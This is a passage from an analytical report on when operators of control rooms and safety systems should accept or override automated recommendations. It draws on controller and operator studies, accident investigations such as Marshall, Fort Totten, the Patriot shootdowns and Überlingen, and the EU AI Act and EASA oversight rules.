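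Suppose an aircraft has to climb through the altitude of another that will cross its path. An optimiser might approve the whole climb because it predicts that the two will pass 6 miles apart, a mile more than the minimum. A controller trained by NATS would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two had passed, so that their separation did not depend on the prediction. A display that checks only the predicted distance would show the optimiser's instruction as safe. A controller who rejected it anyway would be applying a stricter safety standard, although the rejection might look like only a preference for a different method.

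Instructors agree fairly well on this standard. In a separate test, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 simulations, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they were as consistent in scoring the agents as the trainees.

An agent that passed the basic course would still have much less of a record than a qualified controller. The course is only the first stage of training, and the version for agents leaves out radio communication.

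### Controllers watch Hawk and Falcon

In the same project, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) also studied what controllers thought of the two agents, Hawk and Falcon. They asked controllers to think aloud while watching the agents manage simulated traffic (*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*). The findings are preliminary, and the paper doesn't report how many controllers took part.

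The display put a green box around one aircraft and coloured circles around "relevant" aircraft, meaning those that limited what the first could safely do. A list in the corner showed the agent's recent instructions. For Falcon, the display also showed the planned routes as magenta lines. Hawk produces only one instruction at a time, so controllers had to infer from the list what its instructions were meant to achieve.

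The circles helped controllers find Hawk's mistakes. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the controllers pointed out that the speed difference was only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". At that rate, two aircraft 10 miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile minimum. In another case, Hawk kept giving an aircraft headings when a competent controller would have let it resume its own navigation. The controllers could see that this was poor work but couldn't tell why Hawk was doing it.

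Falcon's behaviour was harder to interpret because it plans for many aircraft together. It first looks for the most efficient route for an aircraft entering the sector. It then identifies the aircraft that this route would affect, and those that they would affect in turn, and adjusts all of their plans jointly. An aircraft may therefore turn because of another that it would never have come near, and a controller has to follow several plans at once to judge the turn. The controllers appreciated seeing complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret".

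Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may not trust an agent, even a transparent and safe one, if it doesn't control traffic to their standards. One controller described becoming steadily more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early. The display probably contributed by making poor decisions easier to notice. In MAHALO, too, acceptance tended to be lower when controllers could see more of the system's reasoning.

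The controllers therefore distrusted the agents partly because they had checked the instructions and found some of them poor. Better displays might help controllers identify the good instructions, but the agents would still give bad ones. The study doesn't show how often controllers would reject either agent's advice on duty, because they only watched and commented, and were not responsible for the traffic.

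### A survey of ships' officers

The officer in charge of a ship's bridge does a job similar to a controller's, using radar and electronic charts to help avoid collisions. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed seafarers and nautical students online through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch.

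Respondents looked at still images of two encounters between ships, one simple and one crowded, and described what they would do. They then saw the images again with the decision of a "maritime assistant" and scores for how much the ship's speed and rudder had influenced that decision. The researchers had made up the assistant's output, which was always correct.

On a five-point scale, respondents were typically neutral on statements expressing trust in the assistant and mildly disagreed with statements calling it deceptive or unreliable. Trust was about the same in both scenarios. It didn't differ significantly by age or experience, which is slight evidence against the idea that veterans are more resistant to new tools, though the groups were small.

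Most respondents said that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. Their own answers had generally been right already, so correct advice gave them nothing to change, and their response does not necessarily mean they rejected it. The survey also could not show whether they would have noticed bad advice.

In their written comments, respondents worried about faulty sensors, jammed or falsified satellite positions, and traffic in which one encounter leads to another. They also mentioned distraction and extra alarms. Some feared that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves. Others saw advantages. One officer thought the time saved could go into "a deeper analysis" of factors the assistant didn't account for. The 100 people who didn't finish the survey may have been less interested in such a tool, so the results could be too favourable.

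### A survey of Nordic grid operators

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports a questionnaire answered by fifteen operators from Nordic grid companies. Unlike the ships' officers, these operators were describing tools they used every day. Svensson's thesis, *Being in Control* (2025), gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same survey. The table converts its percentages into numbers of people.

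| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with my current support tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| The tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am optimistic about more automated tools | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| More automated tools will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |

These operators were unhappy with the tools they had but mostly wanted more automation. One reason is that the Nordic electricity market is moving from hourly to 15-minute trading periods. One operator said that people couldn't do by hand every 15 minutes what they had been doing every hour. A general aversion to algorithms doesn't easily explain attitudes like these.

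Operators complained that their companies introduced tools before testing them fully, sometimes with little training, and that developers were slow to fix bugs. One described the frustration when "complicated systems spit out the wrong answers" or stop working just when operators rely on them. The same operator doubted that people in the job wanted to become experts in fixing bugs and understanding algorithms.

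Participants mostly described checking as a burden. "We double-check everything," wrote an analyst, who would have preferred to calculate once and trust the result. An operator who balances supply and demand spent much of the time validating forecasts, and expected this problem to grow with automation. In separate interviews for the thesis, someone from a grid company predicted that automation would make it more important to get the input data right in advance. If so, some checking would move from the recommendation to the data behind it, and would happen earlier, when operators are under less pressure.

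The fifteen people who answered Svensson's questionnaire can't represent all Nordic grid operators, and the response rate is unknown. Svensson sent the questionnaire through a contact at each company, but not all the contacts replied, and the companies keep confidential how many operators they have. The questions also covered support tools in general, so the answers aren't specifically about AI recommendations.

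### Ratings of trust

Much of the research on AI advice in control rooms relies on what people say about it. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) reviews this research to find lessons for railways. It analyses 25 studies published since 2015 on trust, explanations or operators' situational awareness. Only two were about railways, and only 11 involved users.

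Twelve of the studies dealt with trust, which researchers typically measured with questionnaires and interviews. Participants in one study answered the question, "How high is your trust in the decisions suggested by the recommendation system?" Mancuso and colleagues conclude that researchers seldom measure trust rigorously and that few studies relate it to whether people can verify the advice.

Trust ratings may not predict what operators will do. In the Berlin life-support experiments, students who had seen the aid fail regained trust in it but kept checking it thoroughly. The trust scores TenneT's operators gave GridOptions have the same limitation. Trust ratings are still useful for comparing how people feel about different tools, but researchers need to observe checking, or at least ask about it directly, to learn about it.

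### Reasons operators give for rejecting advice

The table lists the reasons that operators in the UK, maritime and Nordic studies gave for ignoring or distrusting a tool, and shows whether each one concerns checking. A reason is marked "indirectly" if the problem would also make checking harder.

| Reason | Who gave it | Concerns checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Many of its warnings are false | A UK controller | No |
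| It fails in certain known situations | UK controllers | No |
| Its decisions fall below professional standards | Controllers watching Hawk and Falcon | No |
| Its plans take a lot of interpreting | Controllers watching Falcon | Yes |
| Its input data may be wrong | Ships' officers | Indirectly |
| It may not cope with complicated traffic | Ships' officers | No |
| It may distract or overload people | Ships' officers | No |
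| Relying on it may erode skills | Ships' officers and grid operators | Indirectly |
| It gives wrong answers or stops working | Grid operators | No |
| It arrives without enough testing or training | Grid operators | Indirectly |
| Its design doesn't suit the people who use it | Grid operators | No |

Of the 11 reasons, one directly concerns checking and three concern it indirectly. This count depends on how one groups the comments, and it does not show how many people held each view. But operators complained more about tools being wrong than about being unable to tell whether they were wrong. In the basic model, these complaints mostly correspond to a low p rather than a high V.

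This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that operators reject recommendations mainly because they are hard to check. None of the surveys included a question about whether operators had the means and time to check a recommendation. An operator who has spent ten minutes discovering an error is also more likely to complain about the error than about the time it took to find. Mistakes do less damage when they are easy to spot, which may be why one UK controller could work with a tool even though, by that controller's account, at least half of the conflicts it flagged were false.

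None of these studies reports anyone giving fear of blame as a reason for rejecting advice, though people may be reluctant to admit it. Koster's operators did mention their responsibility, but as a reason for checking advice.

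## Accident investigations

Official accident investigations cover wrong decisions that did serious harm, which interviews and records of use seldom do. Investigators can also obtain alarm logs, recorded phone calls and testimony that researchers rarely see.

### The pipeline rupture at Marshall

Enbridge, a Canadian company, runs oil pipelines across North America from a control centre in Edmonton. On 25 July 2010 its Line 6B broke open at Marshall, Michigan, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Control centre staff took more than 17 hours to realise this. The table follows the reconstruction in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents.

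| Time | What the staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58–6:05 pm | A sudden loss of pressure at Marshall, then the most severe kind of leak alarm | An analyst blamed a gap in the oil, and the alarm cleared once the flow stopped |
| 4:04–5:03 am | Repeated leak alarms after a restart, and almost no pressure beyond Marshall | Pumped for about an hour |
| 6:35 am | The same evidence | The analyst called the alarm "false", and a supervisor approved another attempt |
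| 7:20–7:52 am | More leak alarms, and still almost no pressure | Pumped for another half an hour |
| 10:16 am | The original pressure drop, which an operator on the next shift had found in the records | A regional manager saw no need to send anyone to look, and approved a third start |
| 11:17 am | A phone call from a gas company worker who had found oil in a creek | Closed the valves within minutes |

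About 843,000 gallons escaped, and the two restarts pumped in 81% of it. By 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

The leak alarms came from software that compared meter readings with the flow and pressure predicted by a model of the pipeline. The model assumed the pipe was full of liquid. If the pressure falls too low, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid (column separation), which makes the software unreliable. Enbridge therefore had specialist analysts interpret the alarms for its operators.

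Column separation was a poor reason to rule out a leak, because oil draining through a hole also leaves a gap. The analysts may have correctly identified a gap but mistaken its cause.

The staff had several quick ways to test the column-separation explanation. Column separation usually occurs where a pipeline crosses high ground, and the elevation profile on their screens showed that the land around Marshall was fairly flat. The alarm history showed only three alarms attributed to column separation on Line 6B in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. Late in the first restart, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons in almost an hour. Enbridge's procedure treated a shortfall of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.

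False alarms explain some of the staff's disbelief. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline safety expert Kuprewicz estimates that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. On that figure alone, it was reasonable to doubt the first alarm. But if we assume that oil going missing while the pressure stays near zero is 100 times as likely with a leak as without one, the probability of a leak rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2, which is too high to justify pumping more oil into the pipe.

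In 2010 the staff had the whole planned shutdown, about ten hours, to investigate before the first restart, so lack of time doesn't explain the mistake. Enbridge required staff to shut the line down if they couldn't resolve such a problem within ten minutes. It had adopted this rule after a rupture in 1991, when the control centre also blamed column separation and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour. In 2010 the staff exceeded the limit during both restarts. On the first, a shift lead relied on a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill the line.

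It was also unclear who was responsible for checking alarms. Control centre staff expected the analyst to declare an alarm valid or false, but under the analysts' flowchart, analysts were only supposed to report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision to the operator. NTSB investigators found that the analyst had in effect become the team's leader, and that the others gave his explanation more weight than the zero pressure reading in front of them. One operator and one shift lead said they weren't familiar with the leak-detection displays, and the training simulator had no leak alarms of this kind.

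The staff rejected a machine's correct warning on the wrong advice of a colleague. The operator at the receiving terminal said he had raised the possibility of a leak with the analyst and both shift leads, but the analyst dismissed it and he was too busy with other problems to pursue it. The operator who ran both restarts told him, "Something about this feels wrong." Enbridge gave its operators the final authority to stop the flow, without fear of repercussions, so they did not need permission to act on such doubts.

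The regional manager reasoned that someone would have noticed the smell and phoned, and nobody in the control centre contacted anyone in Marshall to ask. Residents had been calling the emergency services since 9:25 the previous evening, but firefighters had looked for a gas leak and found none.

### The Washington Metro collision

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, including the driver of the moving train. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the automatic control system had stopped detecting the stationary train, so it signalled the one behind to travel at 55 miles an hour.

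The Metro detects trains by sending an electrical signal through each section of track. A train's wheels divert the signal before it reaches the receiver, so a missing signal means the section is occupied. At Fort Totten, faulty equipment produced a stray signal that resembled the real one, which made the section look empty when a train was in it. This happened with almost every train for five days after a crew replaced a component on 17 June. Most trains coasted through to the next section, which detected them. The train that was hit had been moving slowly in heavy traffic, and it stopped with its whole length inside the faulty section.

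The fault would have set off alarms in the control centre throughout those five days. But the Metro's track circuits produced about 8,000 such alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds, and about 100 of the 3,000 circuits caused most of them. Managers had classified these alarms as minor. If a controller didn't respond to one within a minute, the software acknowledged and deleted it. The symbol on the map also returned to normal whenever the circuit seemed to recover.

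NTSB investigators concluded that so many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision. This makes Fort Totten a weaker example of dismissed warnings than Marshall. The investigators inferred the desensitisation from the number of alarms, and did not describe any controller who saw the relevant one and ignored it. It was also unclear what a controller was supposed to do about such an alarm. The second train began moving again only about 48 seconds before the crash. The controllers' map offered no independent check because it relied on the same track circuits that had stopped detecting the first train.

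Maintenance staff had five days and better means of checking. The crew that replaced the component saw the circuit flickering between occupied and vacant. The maintenance desk opened a work order that morning, but nobody acted on it before the crash.

Other technicians tested the circuit later the same day, unaware of the work order. They laid a metal bar, called a shunt, across the rails near one end of the section to imitate a train's wheels. The circuit detected the shunt, so the technicians concluded that the circuit was safe, but it was failing to detect almost every train. After the crash, investigators repeated the test at three points. The circuit detected the shunt at that same end, missed it in the middle and detected it only intermittently at the other end.

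The Metro's engineers had developed a better test after a similar fault nearly caused two collisions in 2005, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew about it. The leader of the crew that replaced the component said she had tested the circuit at three points and that it had detected all three shunts. The circuit's records were too erratic to confirm this.

The driver of the second train had little chance to correct the error. Her train was in automatic mode, as the rules required, and a curve and a fence hid the train ahead. She pressed the emergency brake but did not have enough distance left to stop.

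### The Patriot missile and the Tornado

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can shoot them down. In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

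As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the Patriot crew. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The system sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence.

The missing reply was weak confirmation that the aircraft was hostile. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that produced no warning in the cockpit. Patriot's software also used the lack of a reply as one of its reasons for classifying an object as hostile, so a crew that treated the silence as support for that classification would have counted the same evidence twice. A second type of query might have worked, but the crew had never received the codes for it. Their communications equipment was still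 coming from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and couldn't see the wider picture of air traffic.

The crew operating the system could have waited, and the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, waiting might have killed the crew. That risk makes V, the loss from checking, very large in the basic model. The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it considered those rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft. It also criticised training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system but not to recognise false alarms. Caplin (2004), the minister who announced the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

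The crew could infer little about this target from Patriot's good record against others. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, hitting eight and probably the ninth. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Misclassifying one in 20,000 of those flights is enough to cause two such errors, and a Patriot unit later shot down an American F-18. All nine of the real targets were ballistic missiles, so the record doesn't show how reliably the system recognised anti-radiation missiles. The criteria for identifying those missiles covered weapons from around the world, and the British inquiry thought they should have been narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

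The F-18 was shot down despite a precaution introduced after the Tornado incident. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that commanders had units keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing, but the system stayed in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. A unit in automatic mode fired at once, and its missile hit the F-18.

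An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, calls this hindsight bias, since the crews did what they were trained to do. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits the recommendation well. Hawley isn't a neutral judge, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and it had not listened. But the British inquiry and the Army itself also found fault with the training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills officers needed to keep track of everything in the air.

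The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are poor at staying alert for hours and then stepping in with a full grasp of the situation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire but had no reason to, and more control would not have given them one without better information about nearby aircraft. The Army later changed its training to teach crews to question the system's classifications.

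### Überlingen and the duty to obey

TCAS is the onboard system that commands airline pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them was working alone at two workstations and noticed the danger late.

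| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of these commands, repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had manoeuvred against the TCAS command. It also blamed international rules that were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction to follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, changed its procedures in 2003, and pilots must now follow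 a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds and little information to decide which instruction was wrong. It was dark, and the controller had told them that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. They couldn't hear the command that the Boeing's crew had received. A controller's radar picture is several seconds old, while TCAS updates about once a second.

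Even a pilot with good judgement can do harm by overriding TCAS, because its commands work as a pair. The two aircraft's systems agree that one will climb and the other descend. Suppose that each pilot, independently, does the opposite of the command in one encounter out of 20. The chance that exactly one of them does so is

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

So in nearly a tenth of encounters, both aircraft would move in the same direction. Letting pilots decide would be worthwhile only if the paired commands were often wrong and pilots could tell when. A grid operator who rejects a switching recommendation doesn't usually face this problem, because nobody else is acting on the assumption that the operator will accept it.

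Pilots can't check a command before obeying it, so the advance testing has to show more than a good average score. Engineers simulate very large numbers of encounters and calculate a risk ratio, the number of collisions with the system divided by the number without it. They have to count both the collisions the system fails to prevent and the new ones it causes. If 100 encounters would have ended in collision without the system, and the system fails to prevent eight of these and causes two collisions in other encounters, the risk ratio is 10%.

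The simulated encounters also have to include people who don't behave as the designers intended. TCAS could reverse its commands partway through an encounter, but it did not do so at Überlingen, even though the Tupolev was descending against its command. Tests in which every pilot obeyed would not have revealed this weakness. A later version, completed in 2008, is better at detecting when one aircraft isn't complying and reversing the commands.

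The consequences of an unnecessary action also matter. An unnecessary TCAS command usually leads to a brief climb or descent, whereas an unnecessary Patriot launch can destroy an aircraft. The Patriot crew was trained to trust the system and fire early, which was almost a duty to obey, but the system's classification criteria had not been adapted to a war in which nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

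### The school in Minab

A more recent case involves AI more directly, but the facts are still disputed. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

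Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Without them, it is impossible to say whether anyone accepted a wrong recommendation in the Minab case, what they could have checked or how long they had. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a person checking the target against the same records would have repeated the error. More than 1,000 targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds or less, though many teams may have worked at once and some may have prepared targets well in advance.

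### Hindsight and selection

Accident investigators select events that ended badly, so their reports can't show how often operators handle similar situations well. In 2005, for example, the Metro's control system lost track of a stationary train, and the driver behind saw it and stopped about 50 feet short. The same thing then happened to the next driver, who stopped about 20 feet short. Both drivers were right to override the automation, but NTSB investigators described their actions only because a later crash led them to look for earlier faults.

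Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Anyone reading the Marshall timeline knows which alarm was real. Enbridge's analysts, however, received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift in 2010, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year, and the great majority presumably had harmless causes. Treating every alarm as a rupture would have meant frequent pipeline shutdowns. A fairer test is whether staff followed a sensible procedure given what they knew, and the criticism of Enbridge holds up by that test. The ten-minute rule and the procedure for missing oil both existed before the accident, and staff could have followed them without knowing the outcome.

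The Patriot crew did better by the same standard. They followed the rules they had, and judging them only by the Tornado they shot down ignores what a delay would have meant if the missile had been real.

Except for Maven, these systems also differ from most newer tools in that they followed rules and models that engineers had written, not patterns learned from data. Enbridge's analysts knew that column separation made their software unreliable, and why. Operators using a machine-learning system may not know its weaknesses, which would make it harder to judge when to doubt an alarm. But they would also be unable to blame a known weakness for a real alarm, as Enbridge's staff did.

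## Legal and regulatory requirements for human oversight

Lawmakers who regulate AI have to decide what operators will need to know before an accident happens. The European Union tries to do this in Article 14 of its 2024 AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems while these are in use. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply.

### Which control rooms the AI Act covers

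The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. They also include systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending ambulances, so tools like those in the Copenhagen and Swedish trials would probably be classed as high-risk.

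The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk AI in May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says that an infrastructure system counts as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure from harm and the organisation using it has been designated a "critical entity" by the state. Tools that only inform or optimise do not count, so a switching planner such as GridOptions is probably excluded.

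The European Commission's draft *Critical Infrastructure* classes software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them "so that they are checked by the human operator". A tool that warns the control centre of a likely outage isn't high-risk either, partly because a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage. The draft therefore exempts some tools from the oversight requirements on the assumption that an operator is already overseeing them. But an operator who can't check a warning may switch loads needlessly, or may stop looking for the outages that the tool misses.

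The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. McCann FitzGerald says that systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private grid company that installs a tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to meet Article 14.

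The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide, notes that under Article 26(2) deployers have duties concerning the competence, training, authority and support of the people who oversee the system. The postponement covers these duties too.

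### The five abilities in Article 14

The text of the European Commission's *Article 14* names five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Human overseers must understand the system's capacities and limitations and be able to monitor it for anomalies. UK air traffic controllers already know where their conflict detector tends to be wrong. But knowing a limitation can mislead people, as it did when Enbridge's staff blamed a real leak alarm on column separation. Noticing that a system has begun to fail is even harder, and few participants in the heart-sound experiment mentioned the AI's decline unprompted.

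Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 describes as a tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. A provider could arguably satisfy this requirement with a warning, but in the Berlin experiments warnings did much less to reduce the bias than letting students see the aid fail. The requirement also covers only over-reliance, so an operator who rejects every recommendation would still meet it.

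The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. For a dispatcher in Copenhagen, this would mean knowing that fewer than one alert in five was right. That helps the dispatcher decide how seriously to take alerts in general, but only the caller's answers can show whether a particular patient's heart has stopped. People may not use the right information even when it is displayed. The Swedish dispatchers gave almost no weight to the colour that showed the model's confidence.

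Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". Operators in the cases described so far mostly had this power, but Enbridge's operators still restarted a broken pipeline. Unrestricted discretion would also be dangerous with a system such as TCAS, whose commands pilots must normally obey. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" probably allows such exceptions.

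Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or stop the system, for instance with a stop button, so that it halts in a safe state. An advisory tool is easy to stop, but operators must then keep managing air traffic or the power grid without it. If Swissgrid switched off its Optimizer, operators would have to choose offers of control energy by hand again, and whether that is safe depends on how well they can still do it.

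### Overriding without a way to check

An operator can have all the authority Article 14 requires and still not know when to use it. For example, a system might make 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right. Following a right recommendation gains 10, and following a wrong one loses 90.

| What the operator does | Wrong recommendations stopped | Right recommendations lost | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
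| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Overrides one in ten at random | 5 | 95 | 4,500 |
| Uses a check that catches 90% of errors and condemns 2% of right advice | 45 | 19 | 6,860 |

The last figure already subtracts 2 for each check. Using the power to override without checking makes the results worse. Real overrides aren't random, but they can still be worse than the advice, as the Swedish dispatchers' overrides were on average.

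Article 14 requires a check only when an AI system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. No equivalent rule covers recommendations in a grid control room or dispatch centre. Requiring two people to verify every switching action would often take too long, and the experiments on two-person crews suggest that a second person watching the same display adds little. A more useful rule would require providers to supply a check that uses independent evidence and fits into the time available.

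A right to override can also expose operators to more blame, because investigators can ask why they didn't use it. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, discussed both liability and the loss of skill in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025).

### Aviation's approach

Annex III of the EU's AI Act doesn't list air traffic control. The Act reaches aviation through changes to the EU's main aviation law, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the detailed rules. EASA proposed general specifications in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation.

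*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) sets out four levels of AI:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting past flight data |
| 1 | Assists a person who gathers information, analyses it or decides | Recommending a heading to a controller |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically, in cooperation with a person who oversees it | Issuing routine instructions while a controller watches |
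| 3 | Operates with little or no human involvement in real time | Running a sector with nobody at the desk |

The examples are illustrative and do not come from EASA. The move from level 1 to level 2 matters most for checking. At level 1, a bad recommendation has no effect until the controller accepts it, but at level 2 the controller has to notice a bad action that the system is already taking. People did this kind of monitoring poorly in the early experiments on complacency.

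EASA comes closer than the AI Act to making verification a condition. It proposes that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may be exempt from formal qualification (proof that a tool is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. In control rooms, this would let designers choose between making advice easy to check and proving beforehand that it rarely needs checking. But a regulator would have to define verification strictly, because a controller's click on "accept" isn't enough, and neither is a contingency study that uses the same faulty forecast as the recommendation.

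EASA wants users to have the information they need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, in a form that suits the safety and operational context. This allows very short explanations when a controller has seconds to decide, which the experts in the study by Hurter's team would have welcomed. But it doesn't by itself ensure that an explanation shows whether the advised heading is safe.

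EASA also recognises that operators can trust AI too little as well as too much, and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that aviation authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The role was not realistic for the controller at Überlingen, who was working alone at two workstations.

*Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith et al., 2025) advises the US Federal Aviation Administration on its own systems for air traffic control, traffic flow management and equipment maintenance. It treats alerts, fault diagnoses and recommended plans as outputs that may all need human factors work. Each type of output calls for a different check. A controller can compare an alert with the radar picture, a technician can test a diagnosis on the equipment, and a flow manager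 has to simulate a plan to see its effects.

### Six options for a controller

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person who is present but can't do either doesn't count as effective oversight. To monitor a system, the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act and have a suitable action available in time.

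They work through air traffic control as an example and give the controller six options. The table adds what each one depends on.

| Option | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation | Good reason to think it is safe |
| Override it | Evidence against it, and a better plan |
| Modify it | A tool that recalculates the result |
| Seek confirmation from pilots, supervisors or ground staff | Someone who knows more, and time to ask |
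| Disable the AI function | The skill and staff to work by hand |
| Escalate to technical support, or log it for later | Engineers who follow it up |

The Spanish flow managers could only accept or reject whole plans, so being able to modify advice would have helped them. Seeking confirmation differs from the other options because a controller often needs some kind of check before choosing sensibly among them. Asking a person may be too slow, or may add nothing if that person is looking at the same evidence. At Marshall, the control centre staff consulted the specialist analyst, who wrongly reassured them.

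Gaube and colleagues think human oversight is almost always feasible in air traffic control. The Überlingen mid-air collision suggests more caution, and they worked through their example only on paper, without testing it in a working centre. The example's main strength is that it spreads oversight beyond the controller. Engineers and experienced supervisors review logs of accepted and rejected recommendations to find recurring errors, and compliance staff check that the organisation follows the rules.

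*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) makes a related criticism of Article 14, which centres on one person and one machine. It argues that professionals develop the expertise to oversee AI through their dealings with colleagues and developers, and that AI may reduce how often they ask each other for advice. The tips that UK controllers trade about their tools within a watch are an example of what could be lost.

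### Whether oversight erodes the skills it needs

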